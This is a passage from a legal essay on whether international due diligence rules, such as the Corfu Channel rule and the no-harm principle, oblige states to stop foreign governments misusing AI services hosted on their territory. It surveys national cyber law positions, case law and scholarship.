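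The July 2025 climate opinion was more detailed but still dealt only with the environment. According to the text published by the United Nations, the court held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to climate change, where it requires heightened vigilance. States also have a customary duty to cooperate, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. What each state must do depends partly on its means, so a rich country with technical expertise must do more than a poor one. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. That holding would help a state harmed through a private AI company if the no-harm rule covered that kind of harm.

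### What a state must know, and what it must do

The main difference between the two rules is what a state must know. The Corfu Channel rule requires knowledge of a particular unlawful use of the state's territory, though Buchan says that constructive knowledge, meaning what the state should have known, is enough. The 1949 judgment is weaker support for this than many citations suggest. The court found that Albania did know, and it used the words "ought to have known" only when it refused to infer knowledge from territorial control. The genocide judgment supports constructive knowledge more directly, though it concerned a duty under a treaty.

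The no-harm rule applies earlier than the *Corfu Channel* duty, when harm is foreseeable but nobody has yet caused any. It can require a state to look for risks, for example through the impact assessments required in *Pulp Mills*. A government that has never examined how foreign operators use AI services therefore has a better defence under *Corfu Channel* than under the no-harm rule.

The rules also differ on what harm they cover. The Corfu Channel principle protects states' rights and sets no express minimum level of damage. The no-harm rule sets a minimum, usually "significant" harm, but does not require the victim to show that the activity was unlawful. The second *Tallinn Manual* (2017), an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, combines the two tests. Its version of the duty, as quoted by Coco and de Souza Dias, covers operations that both affect another state's rights and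 have "serious adverse consequences" for it.

This matters for espionage, which accounts for much of the known misuse of AI models by states. International law does not clearly prohibit spying as such. If a foreign intelligence service uses a model to sort stolen emails, the victim state may struggle to identify a right that the operation violated. It may therefore be unable to rely on Corfu Channel, even if the theft caused serious harm.

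Both rules limit a state's duty to what it can do, but only the Alabama arbitrators dealt directly with a government that lacked legal powers, and they did not accept that excuse. Buchan resolves the tension by dividing the duty into two obligations. The first is an obligation of result: every state must have a minimum of laws and institutions capable of preventing and punishing harmful conduct, although it has wide discretion over the details. The second is an obligation of conduct, which requires the state to make reasonable use of those laws and institutions against threats it knows of or should know of. The distinction is sensible, since otherwise a state could avoid the duty by giving its officials no powers. But the Corfu Channel judgment does not divide the duty this way, and Buchan's first obligation is much more demanding than anything the court required of Albania.

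Which measures are reasonable depends on the time available and the danger. Albania had two hours and only needed to send a warning, while Uruguay had years and needed regulations, inspections and an assessment.

### Why digital harm fits the no-harm rule badly

The International Law Commission tried to codify part of the no-harm rule in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from its better-known articles on state responsibility. Under Article 3, the state where an activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or minimise the risk of it. Other articles require the state to authorise a risky activity in advance, assess the risk and notify the states it may affect. A host state that applied this scheme to AI services would have to license them and consult its neighbours.

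Article 1, however, limits the scheme to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from, for example, a government's monetary policy. According to its commentary, the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity. In the commentary's example of a weapons depot, the articles cover the risk that the depot will explode but not the possibility that somebody will use the weapons in a war.

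An AI service is more like the depot before a war than the depot on fire. In the hypothetical attack on State C's hospitals, the model in State B only produced text, and the operator chose to use it for harm. Any physical injury to patients did not result from the physical properties of the computers in B. Other misuse, such as stealing records or spreading propaganda, may have no physical effect. The articles would apply more naturally to the pollution or water use of the data centre that runs the model.

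The customary rule is arguably broader than the Commission's text. The Commission limited its articles partly to keep the project manageable, so custom may extend further. The Trail Smelter tribunal spoke of protecting other states from "injurious acts by individuals", which need not involve pollution. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that general rules apply to new technology unless states have agreed otherwise, and they point to a 2011 Council of Europe recommendation that extends the no-harm principle to disruption of the internet. But the International Court of Justice has developed the rule through environmental disputes, in which industry itself causes the damage. None of those cases involved a hostile foreign government misusing a lawful service. Corfu Channel is a much closer precedent for that situation.

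### Telegraph lines in wartime

Hague Convention V of 1907, which covers neutrality in land war, contains a rule that weighs against such a duty. Under Article 8, a neutral state need not forbid or restrict belligerents' use of telegraph or telephone cables, or of wireless equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them. If State A, at war with State C, sent military orders over a commercial telegraph line in neutral State B, B could let the messages pass.

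The rule accompanies Article 7, which says that a neutral state need not stop the export of arms to either side. Together, the two rules largely let private traders decide whether to trade with countries at war. States were stricter about warships fitted out in neutral ports, as Britain had learned. They also placed some limits on belligerents' communications. Article 3 forbids belligerents to set up their own military wireless stations on neutral territory, and Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent it.

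A host state might argue that an AI service is the modern equivalent of the public telegraph, open to any paying customer, but this argument has two difficulties.

Article 8 belongs to the law of neutrality, which applies during an armed conflict between states. Most known state-backed misuse of AI takes place outside such conflicts. Corfu Channel weighs against the argument that the law should not demand more of a host state in peace than in war. Another Hague convention required states to give notice of mines only in wartime, but the court did not take this to mean that they had no such duty in peacetime. It based Albania's duty on general principles, including considerations of humanity that it called "even more exacting in peace than in war". Article 8 also says only that a neutral state is "not called upon" to restrict communications. It does not clearly cancel a separate duty to act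 once the state knows that someone is using its territory for a particular unlawful attack.

The other difficulty is that a telegraph company only carries the sender's message, while an AI model can write the code for an intrusion, find a weakness in a network or translate messages to a potential informant. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* extends Article 8 to networks that, like the telegraph, carry traffic unchanged, even when the traffic is itself a cyber weapon. Extending it to a service that makes the weapon would be a much larger step. A host state would probably do better to compare the service with arms exports under Article 7, although it would then be conceding that the service supplies more than communication.

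If the Hague rules did apply, they would also restrict a host state's freedom to choose who can use services on its territory. Under Article 9, a neutral state that limits access to communications must treat both belligerents alike. If B were neutral and blocked A's operators but not C's, it would violate that article.

### One general duty or several?

Some lawyers would avoid these difficulties by treating due diligence as a general principle that applies to every activity on a state's territory. C would then not need to fit an AI service into a rule about mines or one about fumes. In *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (*International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, 2019), McDonald argues that no such principle exists. McDonald was then an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office.

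On McDonald's account, due diligence is a standard of care that belongs to particular rules, so whether a state must be diligent, and how diligent, depends on the rule it is accused of breaking. McDonald reads the main cases this way. In *Corfu Channel*, the court derived Albania's duty from three existing principles. In *Pulp Mills*, it interpreted a treaty about one river. The Congo accused Uganda of failing in an "obligation of vigilance", but backed the phrase with provisions from seven treaty regimes. In the genocide case, the court expressly declined to set a general rule for all obligations of prevention, because their content varies with the wording of the treaty and the acts to be prevented.

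McDonald also argues that officials could become reluctant to take any precautions if every precaution might later count as evidence of a legal duty, since governments often take them without saying whether the law requires it. This is plausible, but McDonald offers examples of British and American practice rather than evidence that a government has ever held back for this reason. It is also an argument about what the law should be, not what it is.

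The case law supports McDonald's central claim, since the court has not held a state responsible for a lack of diligence in the abstract. But one of the three principles that McDonald finds behind Albania's duty is that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against other states' rights. If that is a rule in its own right, C can rely on it without any wider doctrine. A narrower reading, from the scholar Sarah Heathcote, whom McDonald quotes, would help B more. Heathcote argues that a state owes diligence only in relation to another state's established rights, such as the right of innocent passage in Corfu Channel, and not its interests. On that reading, C would have to identify a right that A's operation violated.

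Like McDonald, Coco and de Souza Dias regard due diligence as a standard of conduct rather than a free-standing obligation. But they count the Corfu Channel and no-harm rules as general duties that already apply to digital technology, alongside duties under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. They argue that this "patchwork" of duties protects states whether or not anyone can prove a special rule for cyberspace. They therefore disagree with McDonald mainly about how far the Corfu Channel and no-harm rules extend. In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) challenges the usual assumption that due diligence belongs only to the primary rules that tell states what to do.

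The International Law Commission has taken up the dispute, adding due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 and appointing Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the study. In the notice for a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asks whether the International Court of Justice has made it possible to recognise a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. Including "interests" would matter a great deal to a state that had suffered espionage or propaganda but could not show that any of its rights had been violated.

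Ridings's first report, dated 4 March 2026, acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear, according to UNIDIR. It proposes looking for elements common to all fields, possibly including digital technology. When the Commission debated the report in July, one member called the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law (Oyarzábal, 2026, *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*). The Commission's conclusions will not by themselves bind states, and a customary duty for AI services would still depend on what governments do and what they accept as law.

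## Do states accept this duty for cyber operations?

Customary law forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments have made many statements about due diligence in cyberspace, but there is almost no recorded practice. Most governments that have taken a position accept a binding duty. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, said in 2021 that it had not found the evidence for one. States at the United Nations have agreed only on a voluntary version.

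### The voluntary norm

In 2015 a UN group of government-appointed experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states use computers and networks. Under norm 13(c), a state "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with these technologies. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report by consensus. The norm's wording is close to that of Corfu Channel, but it uses "should" where the court described an obligation.

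The norm is also narrower than the court's rule. It covers only internationally wrongful acts, which a private person cannot commit. It therefore applies when State A's intelligence service uses a computer in State B but, read literally, not when a criminal gang does the same. The experts dealt with non-state actors in a separate paragraph, also using "should".

A later expert group, with members from 25 states, explained the norm in 2021. If a state was aware, or had received notice in good faith, that a wrongful operation was coming from or passing through its territory, the group expected it to take all appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the operation. According to UNIDIR, the group did not require states to monitor all activity on their territory. The 2021 text closely resembles a legal duty because it has a knowledge requirement and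 a standard of effort, but the experts kept it in the voluntary part of their report.

All UN members could join the working group that ran from 2021 to July 2025. In its final report, which appears in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), states repeated norm 13(c) and welcomed further discussion of it. In the section on international law, however, they mentioned due diligence only as a topic for discussion, on which they had expressed views "without prejudice to their positions". Gronke and Steinbrecher's chapter on the negotiations, *International law* (2026), reports that states could not agree on the duty's limits or whether it was binding. According to Digital Watch, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those that complained during the final session that the draft did not adequately reflect the discussions.

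The final report's section on threats notes that large language models have made malicious activity easier, for example through AI-generated malware. The report does not connect this with norm 13(c) or due diligence.

The word "should" makes the norm non-binding, so a state that ignores it does not break international law for that reason alone. Other states can criticise it or respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats. They cannot claim compensation for a breach of the norm. The 2025 report leaves open whether a binding rule exists alongside the norm, stating that norms do not replace or alter states' obligations under international law.

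Governments have nonetheless drawn different conclusions from the voluntary wording. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that, because states had called this a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Canada wrote in 2022 that agreement on a voluntary norm did not rule out a binding one, and that it was still studying the matter. Japan considers norm 13(c) related to a legal obligation.

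Canada's reading is better. Under norm 13(f), from the same list, a state "should not" conduct or knowingly support activity contrary to its international obligations that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Such activity is illegal by definition, so states were willing to use "should" for conduct that the law already forbids. The British argument still has some merit, because the states that consider the duty binding tried for years to get this recognised in the UN texts and failed.

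### Governments that accept a binding duty

By July 2025, 35 states had published national positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, up from the 23 that Gronke and Steinbrecher found at the end of 2021. That is less than a fifth of the UN's members, although regional bodies speak for many more. CCDCOE quotes the due diligence passages from most of these positions.

In 2019, France described the duty as a customary obligation on states to ensure that others do not use their territory for wrongful acts. In its view, a breach may justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state takes to make the offender comply. A breach does not by itself justify the use of force.

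Ireland's 2023 position is among the most detailed. Ireland calls due diligence a "primary rule of international law", so a state that breaks it is internationally responsible. In its view, a state must take all feasible measures to end operations from its territory, or by people within its jurisdiction, that affect another state's rights and cause that other state serious harm. It must also act earlier if it knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend such an operation. Ireland acknowledges that states do not agree on how far this preventive element extends.

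Denmark said in 2023 that states must take all reasonable measures to stop or prevent a harmful operation, but only where the harm goes beyond inconvenience or minor disruption. It expected the precise limits of the duty to "develop and crystalize in the coming years".

The African Union's common position of January 2024 carries particular weight because the union has 55 member states, more than have published national positions. The position requires a state to take feasible measures against a wrongful act that it knows or should know is coming from or passing through its territory. How much the state must do depends on its technical and financial means. Like McDonald, the African Union holds that due diligence operates through other legal rules, but it affirms the Corfu Channel obligation as binding. All European Union members also support the EU's 2024 declaration on international law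 in cyberspace, which covers due diligence, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*.

In its *National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025), Thailand accepts an obligation to take reasonable and proportionate measures against operations from its territory that have significant adverse consequences for other states. But it adds that the obligation applies when "non-State actors" conduct the operations, so on a strict reading, Thailand would owe nothing under this rule if a foreign intelligence officer conducted them.

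Other governments clearly apply the duty to operations by foreign states. Norway's 2021 position is the most useful for a case like the hospital attack, in which A's operator never enters B, because Norway considers it irrelevant whether the attacker is a state and whether the attacker is physically present or uses the territory's computers remotely. The Netherlands takes the same view. It says that if an attack came through servers in another country, it could ask that country to shut them down even if nobody had established who was behind the attack.

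| State or body | Is it enough that the state should have known? | How serious must the harm be? |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | Sufficiently serious, not necessarily physical |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | Serious |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes, in principle | Serious |
| Denmark (2023) | Not stated | Significant |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Not stated |
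| Thailand (2025) | Not stated | Significant |

Norway also suggests that a state is more likely to meet the "should have known" test if the attackers used well-known, easily detected malware than if they used something sophisticated and new.

The states that support the duty disagree about prevention and about what a state must tell the victim. Norway sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations, whereas Costa Rica wants basic precautions in place beforehand, such as a cybercrime law and an emergency response team. Austria says a state must inform the victim, while Italy says there is no general obligation to share information. Costa Rica's 2023 position covers the widest range of harm. It accepts the no-harm rule as well as the Corfu Channel rule, and applies the no-harm rule to non-physical harm, including disinformation that injures individuals.

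Despite these differences, all the supporters would require a state to act if it knew of a continuing and serious operation by private hackers on its territory and could stop it. Most would also require this if the hackers worked for a foreign government.

However, sorting governments into supporters and opponents can be misleading. CCDCOE lists Australia as a supporter, but quotes a 2020 text in which Australia says only that a state "should take reasonable steps". It lists Canada among the states that treat the duty as voluntary, but Canada has not decided whether it is.

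### Governments that doubt it

In 2021 the United States said it had not identified the state practice or *opinio juris* that would make due diligence a general obligation under international law. It added that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. Despite the word "must", the United States was probably describing the behaviour it expects, since it had just declined to recognise a general legal duty.

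Israel argued in December 2020 that due diligence suits environmental law because a state usually controls or oversees the polluter, for example by regulating a power plant. It said that cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised, and that cooperation between national computer emergency teams is voluntary. The voluntary cooperation is a strong argument against a duty, but private ownership is a weaker one, because Canada was held responsible for pollution from the Trail smelter, which was also private.

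CCDCOE quotes New Zealand's 2020 statement, which the government has since revised. MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), a notice from the foreign ministry, lists due diligence as one of three subjects the government revised. But in New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), the government is still "not yet convinced" that a cyber-specific obligation exists. If one does, New Zealand would limit it to cases where a state actually knows of the activity. In a new paragraph on notification, New Zealand says it expects a state that receives a credible warning to respond appropriately, in proportion to its capacity.

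Argentina went further than any of these governments in February 2020, when it told a UN meeting that international law contains no due diligence obligation for cybersecurity. In 2021, Singapore asked for more clarity about the practical applications of due diligence in cyberspace, "if any".

China's position is unclear. In its 2021 paper on sovereignty, it declares that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that undermine "national security or interests". "Shall" implies an obligation, and the wording protects a state's interests as well as the rights that the Corfu Channel rule covers. But in that passage China does not mention due diligence or say whether it is describing existing law. In the UN working group, China joined Russia, Iran and others in calling for a new treaty, arguing that existing law does not necessarily apply to cyberspace automatically.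 Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only France has clearly accepted the duty as existing law.

States that doubt the duty is binding expect much the same behaviour as those that accept it once a state has received a credible warning. They disagree about the consequences of doing nothing. If the duty is binding, the victim state can demand reparation and, under certain conditions, take countermeasures. If it is not, the victim state can only complain or retaliate lawfully.

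### The Tallinn Manual

Many of the supporters' formulations resemble those in the second *Tallinn Manual* (2017), which CCDCOE sponsored. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence over its territory and any computer infrastructure its government controls elsewhere. Under Rule 7, this means taking all feasible measures to end an operation that affects another state's rights and has serious consequences for that state. Ireland cites Rule 7 as the source of its wording.

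Tallinn Manual 2.0 treats Rule 6 as existing law, and its experts agreed on this unanimously. The experts who worked on the first edition, in 2013, were much more divided. They could not agree on whether a state was bound if it merely should have known of an operation, whether the duty covered states through which an operation only passed, or whether it applied to attacks that nobody had yet launched.

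In 2017 the group accepted that constructive knowledge was enough. It also applied the duty to transit states, provided that they knew or should have known of the operation and could feasibly stop it. The experts rejected a general duty to take precautions, such as monitoring networks, against attacks that might never happen, but they said a state must act before an attack if somebody was already taking concrete steps to launch it.

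The manual has more influence than legal authority. Individual experts wrote it, and states did not vote on the text. Two years before it appeared, the project's director acknowledged that many states opposed the duty. Even governments that agree with Rule 6 do not accept everything else in the manual. France, for example, rejects the majority view among the experts that a state may use force in self-defence against another state that is unwilling or unable to stop private hackers from launching a large-scale attack.

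### Does cyberspace need its own rule?

Scholars disagree largely about who bears the burden of proof. Coco and de Souza Dias place it on anyone who claims that cyberspace is an exception to the general rules, and states have repeatedly accepted that international law applies there. On this view, the law they accepted includes the Corfu Channel rule, and applying it to computers requires no separate state practice, just as applying it to a new type of ship would not. Buchan reached a similar conclusion in 2016.

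Britain and New Zealand doubt that a rule specific to cyberspace exists. This argument is compatible with their doubt, because a general rule could cover the same conduct. It does not resolve the objection of the United States, which rejects the claim that due diligence is a general obligation.

Coco and de Souza Dias also cite an April 2020 declaration in which the EU called on every country to exercise due diligence and take action against anyone conducting malicious cyber operations from its territory. This is weak evidence of a legal duty, because the EU asked for action "consistent with international law" but did not say that the law required it. Japan, which accepts the duty, funded Coco and de Souza Dias's research, although they state that their views are not necessarily Japan's.

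Sceptics reply that the rule from *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines, does not extend to computers. If cyberspace needs its own rule, that rule must meet a demanding test to count as custom. In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the International Court of Justice required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests were specially affected. The United States is surely specially affected by cyber operations, both as a host of digital services and as a target.

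The sceptics' best evidence is that no state is known to have stopped a cyber operation because it believed it owed this to another state under international law. Governments do shut down criminal servers and warn foreign victims, but they have other reasons, such as enforcing domestic law or protecting a useful relationship, so these actions do not show that they believe international law requires them.

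Some of the sceptics' other arguments are less persuasive. They point out that many capable states, including France and the Netherlands, conduct cyber operations against foreign systems. But breaking into a foreign network is different from tolerating someone else's attack from one's own territory, and both France and the Netherlands accept a duty not to tolerate such attacks. Sceptics also argue that a duty covering every activity would turn many voluntary standards into law, such as those meant to prevent a banking collapse from spreading abroad. The Corfu Channel rule would not do this, because it covers only acts contrary to another state's rights, and a bank failure does not usually violate those rights.

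Another concern is that governments would use a broad duty to justify surveillance and censorship. Austria, Norway, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic support the duty but have tried to prevent this by saying that it does not require general monitoring. Austria adds that the duty is no excuse for infringing human rights. Without general monitoring, however, a government will learn of most operations only from others, which limits what the duty can achieve.

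The argument for a binding duty is reasonable but has not prevailed. It is strongest against a state that has accepted the duty in its published position, such as Norway or Ireland, because that state would have to explain why its words do not apply. The argument is much harder to make against the United States. Under a widely accepted doctrine, a state is not bound by a customary rule if it openly and consistently objected while the rule was forming. It is unclear whether this doctrine would protect the United States, because its 2021 statement was more a finding about the evidence than an objection.

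### What would change the answer

National positions are evidence of what states believe the law to be. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, a report on the 2025 positions, goes further and counts them as state practice. But a statement is easy to make, and a government may publish one to influence the law as well as to describe it. Thailand, for instance, hopes its position will contribute to the global discussion, and says the position creates no new obligations for Thailand.

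More convincing evidence would come from governments acting on a specific case and giving legal reasons. Suppose the Netherlands asked another country to shut down a server, as in its own example. Shutting it down would support a binding duty if that country declared that international law required it, but not if it acted as a courtesy or gave no reason. Governments often handle such requests confidentially, so there may be relevant practice that outsiders cannot cite.

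If a victim state publicly and formally held a host state responsible for ignoring a warning, other governments' reactions would also show whether they accepted the legal basis of the claim. If the host argued in its defence that it had taken all reasonable measures, it would come close to conceding that the duty existed. If it replied that it had no such duty, and other states agreed, the sceptics' case would be stronger.

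The account bans by Anthropic and OpenAI do not count as state practice, because private companies imposed them under their own policies. A law requiring such bans would count as state practice, but it would show *opinio juris* only if the government had adopted it believing it owed other states that duty.

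## Would the duty cover AI services, and what would it require?

Assume that the Corfu Channel duty binds every state in cyberspace. CCDCOE breaks it down into six conditions, and a host state violates the duty only if all of them hold:

1. A foreign state or a private actor violates the victim state's rights.
2. It does so from or through the host state's territory, or through infrastructure that the host state controls.
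3. The act would also have been unlawful if the host state had committed it.
4. The act has serious adverse consequences for the victim state.
5. The host state knows of the act or should know of it.
6. The host state can act but does not take all feasible measures.

There is little scholarship on how these conditions apply to AI services, and recent work is mostly about governments' own use of AI. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (Marques, 2026), for example, discusses states that use AI to find vulnerabilities and support cyber operations. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop about military cyber operations. Some participants thought that AI changed these operations in degree but not in kind, so existing law was generally sufficient. Others warned that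 AI-enabled attacks might soon exceed states' capacity to deal with them.

*From Compute to Coercion* (Luo, 2026) comes closest to this question. Luo asks how states could meet their due diligence obligations, "where applicable", by regulating the companies that supply computing power. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) applies both the Corfu Channel duty and the no-harm rule to AI, but the chapter was written in July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and mainly concerns autonomous weapons, biased systems and malfunctions.

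Other publications use the term "due diligence" for something different from a state's duty to stop another state from misusing its territory. The UN human rights office uses it for systematic checks on an AI system's risks to human rights, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) describes guidance for companies.

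### Several host states for one service

Suppose an American company runs its model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and State A's operator buys access through a reseller in a third country. The Emirates best fits the territorial condition because the computers are there. In the view of Norway and the Netherlands, it would not matter that the operator never entered the Emirates.

Whether the United States also meets the condition depends on the wording of the duty. CCDCOE extends it abroad only to infrastructure that the state controls, and the American government does not control a private company's servers in the Emirates. Ireland's position also covers operations "by persons within its jurisdiction", but A's operator, not the company, is conducting this one. The broader Czech and Italian positions, which CCDCOE quotes, cover "activities in cyberspace falling under their jurisdiction",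 and an American company's sale of access to its model is arguably such an activity.

The International Law Commission has not settled the point. Oyarzábal, one of its members, warned in July that a strictly territorial duty may be poorly suited to cyberspace. UNIDIR offers a more practical guide by making the duty depend on the state's power over the source of the risk. The American company can cancel an access key wherever the model runs, and the US government can regulate the company. The Emirati government could shut down the data centre, but it might be unable to find and close a single account. On this approach, the United States would bear more responsibility than the Emirates.

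The reseller's country resembles a state that an attack merely passes through. Its government may still be best placed to identify the operator, since the reseller may be the only business that dealt with the operator directly. The six conditions do not limit the duty to one state, so each of the three countries would be judged on what it knew and what it could have done.

### Which misuse violates a state's rights?

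In the hypothetical attack, A's operator used a model in State B to copy patient records from hospitals in State C and disable their laboratory systems. Whether this violated C's sovereignty depends partly on an older dispute about hacking, which *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes. Most Western governments accept that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, but only if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Disabling the laboratory systems would meet that test. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a foreign state as a violation, so they would also count copying the records.

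The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies instead on the rule against intervention, which a state breaks only through coercion, meaning pressure on matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. The United States has avoided taking a clear position.

Espionage usually leaves the victim's systems working, so it violates sovereignty only on the French and African view. Kurosaki argues that customary law is moving toward that view. Governments now regard AI models as national security assets, and a spy can copy a model's weights without damaging anything. This plausibly describes governments' interests, but the United States and the United Kingdom have not changed their legal positions.

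A government that wants to spy abroad has a reason to define other states' rights narrowly. If that definition prevails, the government also has less duty to act against foreign spies who use its AI companies. Under the third condition, C could not demand that the United States stop conduct that would have been lawful if the United States had done it itself. Whether the conduct would have been lawful depends on international law, not on Washington's view of it, and no court has settled the dispute.

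Influence operations are harder still to fit into the test. Coco and Dias argue that disinformation about elections and medical treatments has undermined victim states' right to non-intervention and their people's rights to health and self-determination. Norway also gives election interference as an example of a wrongful cyber operation. But most propaganda tries to persuade people, which does not count as coercion. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer, 2024) excludes harmful content from the definition of cyber harm. Luo argues that influence operations can cumulatively restrict a state's choices without clearly breaking any rule, and would regulate providers rather than stretch the rules on force.

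Distillation fails this condition because, when a Chinese laboratory distils Claude, the victim is a company in the host state and no other state's rights are at stake. The United States might accuse China of failing to restrain its laboratories. That claim would be difficult even on the French and African view, because the laboratories are companies and used the service through its ordinary channel. If breaking a website's terms of use violated sovereignty, so would a great deal of trivial conduct. Kreuzer does regard economic harm, including the theft of trade secrets, as an emerging category of significant cyber harm, but that argument would also be directed at China, not at the host state.

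A victim of espionage or propaganda could try invoking the no-harm rule, which does not require a violation of rights. Coco and Dias think the rule covers any use of AI on a state's territory that significantly harms people or property in another state, including data theft and disinformation. To show that it extends beyond physical harm, they cite state practice on revenue lost when boundaries were drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. These examples show that states sometimes count financial and psychological losses as harm, but they are weak evidence that the rule covers a foreign government's deliberate misuse of a lawful service.

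### Helping to prepare an attack launched from elsewhere

No attack traffic left B in the hospital case, so the duty might not apply to B if it covers only operations launched from or passing through a state's territory.

Several governments use broader language. The Netherlands includes activities that use networks on a state's territory, and Norway includes remote use of a state's infrastructure. The UN experts' 2021 report, as quoted by UNIDIR, says that a state should not permit another state to "use ICTs within its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts". A's operator certainly used computers in B, but doubt remains about whether the operator used them to commit the attack or only to prepare it.

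Whether the attack took place partly in B depends on what the model did. It would be strange to say so if the model only corrected the grammar of an email. But if it chose each command, read the result and chose the next, it helped carry out the attack, even though the commands ran elsewhere. The 2025 espionage campaign was much closer to this second case, since Claude did most of the tactical work. Writing malicious code that the operator uses a month later falls somewhere between the two.

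The *Alabama* award gives some support for including preparation, because the warship left Britain and fought elsewhere. B could reply that its company only exported a tool, and that the Hague rules do not even require neutral states to stop arms exports.

Hosting weakens that argument. A rifle maker loses control of a rifle once it ships it, but a hosted model produces each answer on the provider's computers, and the provider can cut off access. The operator keeps using B's territory as long as the account remains open. An open-weight model that the operator downloaded from B would be much more like the rifle.

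The case law does not settle how large the contribution must be. One sensible threshold comes from the law of complicity. The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility says that assistance must contribute significantly to a wrongful act but need not be essential to it. Under that threshold, C would not have to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. No provider has been able to show this for any real operation.

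### What the company knows and what the government knows

The company in B may notice the operator long before B's government does, but the company's knowledge does not automatically count as B's. A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own, and it would be odd to apply a looser rule to its knowledge. If the company tells no one what it has found, B has no actual knowledge.

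B acquires actual knowledge when the company tells the police or another authority. The US government knew about the 2025 espionage campaign by 17 December at the latest, when a congressional hearing discussed it in depth, according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. By then Anthropic had closed the accounts it had found.

If only actual knowledge counted, as New Zealand would prefer, B could protect itself by making sure nobody told it anything. Constructive knowledge is meant to prevent this. Kreuzer cites Judge Alvarez, who wrote in a separate opinion in *Corfu Channel* that a state has a "duty to have known" of harmful acts wherever it has local authorities. Kreuzer looks for circumstances that should have alerted the government, such as a sharp rise in network traffic, a familiar malware signature, unusual password activity or large data transfers.

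Such signs might reveal a server sending out an attack, but they would reveal little about A's operator, whose encrypted requests look like any other customer's. The useful evidence is in the company's records, so the dispute is about whether B should have looked there.

Kreuzer argues that B need not monitor everything, because general monitoring would violate human rights law. But Kreuzer says a state must use the information sources it already has and create at least the basic laws and institutions that allow it to learn of harmful activity. On this view, B could not avoid responsibility by having no office to receive warnings.

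B could also require companies to report misuse, which would be less intrusive than if B read prompts itself. Kreuzer's example is the European Union's NIS 2 directive, under which operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents that have a substantial impact on their services. That wording would miss most misuse of AI, because the service still works while someone misuses it. B's law would have to define suspicious use instead. Kreuzer considers reporting laws best practice rather than an obligation, since states' practice is not yet consistent. B would not be in breach merely because it lacked one.

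B's government may also know in general terms that foreign agencies misuse AI services, because providers publish reports about it. Coco and Dias similarly argue that a state should foresee the harm from AI malfunctions, because AI is well known to fail in situations it was not trained for. But B can know that some customers are spies without knowing which ones, and the Corfu Channel duty concerns particular acts. General knowledge matters more under the no-harm rule.

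The answer also depends on what else B can see. Oyarzábal points out that technological capability raises the standard of what a state should know. If B's intelligence service was watching A's rented server and saw it connect to the AI company every night, C would have a strong argument that B should have asked the company about the account. C would have a much weaker argument against a small country that only rents out space for a data centre.

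Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* (2026) proposes dropping the knowledge requirement and obliging states to adopt the highest cybersecurity standards they can afford. The proposal addresses a real difficulty for victims, but it assumes that the current duty requires proof of actual knowledge, which many governments deny. It would also do little about the misuse of AI services. Nobody hacked the company in B. A paying customer misused its model, and better security would not have prevented that.

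### Serious harm and feasible measures

The attack on C's hospitals would easily meet the requirement of serious consequences. The test concerns the effect of the whole operation, so B could not object that the model's contribution was modest. It is less clear whether campaigns that do a little harm to many people would meet the requirement. Kreuzer would count cumulative harm, which could help a state whose citizens had received thousands of fraudulent messages, but governments have not said how they would add up such harm.

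What B must do depends on its capacity. CCDCOE quotes Austria's standard, the care that one can reasonably expect from an average "good government", and Austria adds that the standard may change with technology. A lack of money is a poor excuse, because closing one account costs almost nothing. A lack of legal power is not a much better one, because Kreuzer notes that any state can legislate, whatever its resources, and the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected Britain's defence that its laws were too weak.

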